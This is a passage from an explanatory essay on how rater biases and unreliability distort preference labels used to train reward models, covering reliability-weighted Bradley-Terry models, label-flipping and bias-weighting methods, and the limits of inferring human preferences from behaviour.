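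Suppose a developer pays raters a $1 bonus for choosing the same answer as a randomly selected colleague. In the earlier example of a shared bias towards long, confident answers, 62% of raters chose the wrong answer, B. A careful rater who knows that A is accurate can expect to earn 38 cents for choosing A and 62 cents for choosing B, and so has a financial incentive to choose the wrong answer.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, mention two other common checks. One is to repeat a question and see whether the rater makes the same choice, but a rater who always picks the longer response would pass. The other is to include "golden questions", to which the developer already knows the answer. These measure accuracy, but only if there are enough of them, and a developer who hires or dismisses raters based on five answers makes a small-sample error. Suppose a good rater is right 80% of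 the time. On a test of 5 questions with a pass mark of 4, 26% of good raters would fail and 19% of people who guess would pass. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, these figures fall to 9% and 6%.

The previous file influenced the loan officers in India less when they earned more for accuracy, which suggests that paying for accuracy can reduce a bias. Raters may also respond differently if they know how developers will use their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the right norms.

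### Giving each rater a reliability

A developer can also leave the raters as they are and allow for the differences between them. Multiplying the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model by a reliability, α, gives each rater a different chance of choosing the better answer:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A is better by 1.0.

| Rater | α | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
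| Reliable | 2 | 88% |
| Guesser | 0 | 50% |
| Reliably wrong | −2 | 12% |

A rater who misread the instructions might mark the worse answer every time. Once the developer reverses those labels, they are as informative as a reliable rater's.

Suppose the developer knows these reliabilities and knows that either A or B is better by 1.0, but not which. The reliable rater chooses A, and the other two choose B. The reliable rater is 7.4 times as likely to choose A if A is better than if B is. The guesser's choice has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way. The third rater is 7.4 times as likely to choose B if A is better than if B is. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the raters judged independently, the odds that A is better are now 7.4 × 1 × 7.4, or about 55 to 1. Using only the reliable rater's label would give odds of 7.4 to 1, and a simple vote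 would favour B.

### When a shared bias looks like reliability

In practice, the developer has to estimate the reliabilities, usually from how often raters agree. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. The first two agree on 74% of comparisons, because both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 2%. The first and third agree on 66%, and the second and third on 62%.

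The developer sees only the agreement rates but can work backwards from them. Let x be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, so that x is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for a guesser and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two raters then agree at a rate of (1 + x₁x₂) / 2, so the three agreement rates give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first rater:

x₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So x₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, which means the rater is right either 90% or 10% of the time. Raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other exactly as often as these three do. The developer has to decide which set of accuracies is true, and normally assumes that most raters are right more often than wrong.

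The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is false when they share a bias. Suppose the longer answer is correct in half of the pairs. Four raters choose the longer answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is correct, and a fifth chooses the correct answer 90% of the time. The four biased raters agree with each other 82% of the time, but each agrees with the fifth only 50% of the time. Judged by agreement, the four look very reliable and the fifth seems to be guessing, even though the four are right only half the time and the fifth is right 90% of the time.

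### Learning whom to trust, ignore or reverse

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, developed a method that estimates each rater's reliability while training the reward model. At each step, it raises the estimate for raters whose labels fit the current reward model and lowers it for those whose labels contradict it. If a rater's estimate falls below zero, the method reverses their labels. The raters don't need to judge the same pairs, because all their labels train the same reward model.

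The method starts with equal trust in every rater and a reward model that scores everything the same, so the larger group of raters determines the direction of the model's first update. Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, running each mixture of raters 200 times.

| Simulated raters | Runs in which the reward model learned the right direction |
|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guesser | 100% |
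| 3 reliable, 1 reliably wrong | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reliably wrong | 0% |

In the last case, the method treated the three wrong raters as reliable and reversed the good rater's labels. It could also fail when most raters were reliable. If the reward model started with large random scores, only 18% of runs with one guesser and 36% of runs with one wrong rater went in the right direction, because the starting scores influenced which raters the method treated as reliable.

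Hosseini and colleagues then used the method to train simulated robots. In one robot-arm task with three reliable raters and one who was consistently wrong, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained directly on the true reward. An existing method that trusts all labels equally hardly ever succeeded, and one that filters out suspicious labels did about half as well as the new method. The researchers acknowledge that the filtering method was not designed for raters who are consistently wrong. When a rater who guessed replaced the one who was consistently wrong, the differences between the methods were smaller. A fairer comparison is with an older model that estimates each rater's chance of giving the right label and can also reverse a rater's labels. On a walking task, that model levelled off at about 850 points, compared with 950 for the new method.

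All the raters were computer programs, and few real raters choose the worse answer almost every time. Someone who likes long answers, for example, is wrong mainly when the better answer is short. The simulation closest to this had one rater who gave reversed labels only part of the time, and the method mostly ignored that rater's labels instead of reversing them. The method also learns a single reliability for each person, so it cannot represent a doctor who judges diagnoses well and probabilities badly.

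### Weighting each label by signs of bias

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give a weight to each label instead of each rater. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The weight, β, takes the place of α in the formula for the rater's choice:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

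θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k sets how sharply the weight falls as D passes θ. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a label with a D of 0.2 has a weight of about 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 has a weight of about 0.05. A correct answer to the Linda problem from a rater with statistical training would keep nearly full weight.

A minority of good labels can then outweigh a majority of bad ones. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With equal weights of 1, the reward model would score the correct answer 1.1 lower than the biased one, because ln(1/3) = −1.1. With weights of 0.05 for the biased labels and 0.95 for the correct one, it would score the correct answer about 2.5 higher.

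Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to reveal biases. The smaller has 205 questions and covers base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size and regression to the mean, among others. The larger has about 30,000 test cases. The researchers created the preference labels themselves, usually making the biased answer win more often, and trained a small language model on them. The table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer on the larger collection.

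| Biased labels for each correct one | Equal weights | Weights based on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model was right 42.4% of the time. With equal weights, labels that were wrong three times out of four produced a model that was wrong 98% of the time, so training enlarged the bias. Other fixed weights and random weights did no better. On the smaller collection, the weighted model scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for the alternatives, but the test had only 21 questions. The training did not significantly change the model's score on an unrelated test of truthfulness.

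These gains came from the judge. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge could recognise more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it did little better than guessing. On the smaller collection, the judge identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. With a judge that accurate, a developer might do just as well to train on its choices and ignore the raters' labels, but Horter and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of weighting those labels.

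The method also needed some known answers. For the larger collection, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts for those. They also chose the values of θ and k that best separated correct labels from biased ones. Ordinary preference data contain no known answers, and a long reply to a medical question may show no obvious sign of a textbook bias.

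### What behaviour cannot reveal

Cai and Li show how two different explanations can fit the same labels. They want to use the choices that ordinary users make between answers from two models, but some users click without reading. They assume that

chance of choosing the stronger model = ½ + attentiveness × (μ − ½)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model. Suppose a user chooses it 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive and find the two models almost equally good, with μ at 0.6. Or the stronger model may always be better, with μ at 1, and the user's attentiveness may be only 0.2. More clicks from the same user would not settle the matter.

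Cai and Li suggest asking experts to label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. If experts preferred the stronger model in 30 of 50 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for μ would be about 46% to 74%. That rules out the second explanation but leaves μ quite uncertain. If μ were 0.7, the same user's attentiveness would be 0.5 instead of 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is much more general. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any actions and any reward, some planner turns that reward into those actions, because a planner can produce the same actions whatever the reward is.

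Suppose a rater chooses the long, confident answer with a mistake in it over the short, accurate one. At least four explanations fit:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| A long, confident answer | Always picks what they want |
| An accurate answer | Mistakes confidence for accuracy |
| A short, cautious answer | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Picks long answers out of habit |

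Most people would reject the third explanation as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a computer could not rule it out by preferring simpler explanations. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the person's actions, so its program cannot be much shorter than a program for the actions alone. The explanation that people want exactly what they do needs little more than a list of their actions, so it is almost as simple as possible. So is the explanation that they want nothing and act by a fixed rule. A realistic account, with human values and particular biases, will probably need a longer program. Any realistic account also has a mirror image of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse.

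The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the first proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and an artificial language could make any explanation short. However, more data would not change the result, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

A rater may sometimes give a label without having any particular preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point to decades of research in which people answered questions without holding any opinion, or made one up on the spot. In such cases, there may be no true preference to recover from the label.

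### What known answers and assumptions add

People can distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make, and often agree about each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what people want and how they err, and that a computer would need some of these assumptions too. The methods for correcting labels all rely on such assumptions. Hosseini and colleagues assume that most raters are reliable, and Horter and colleagues assume that a choice is a mistake when it matches a bias that psychologists have described.

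For questions of fact, known answers can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose a developer gives raters 200 pairs in which one answer is known to be correct. The correct answer is the long, confident one in half the pairs and the short one in the other half. The raters are right 92% of the time in the first half and 38% in the second. The bonus they give to long, confident answers is half the difference between the log-odds of these shares, or about 1.5.

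The developer can now correct labels for pairs with no known answer. If 38% of raters prefer the short answer, the apparent gap is −0.5, and adding back the bonus gives 1.0, so the short answer is probably better. Multiplying the gap by a reliability could not reverse the order, because any positive multiplier would leave the long answer ahead. With 100 labels of each kind, the estimate of the bonus has a margin of error of about 0.4, which is small enough here but too large when two answers are close. The bonus may also differ on harder questions, where raters have less to judge by besides length and tone.

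A developer can't use known answers about facts to learn how much detail people want, but could show raters the mistake in the long answer and ask them to choose again. Those who switch presumably wanted accuracy and had been misled, while those who still choose the long answer may really prefer it. This method reasonably assumes that the better-informed choice is the true one, but some raters may switch only to please the person who pointed out the mistake.
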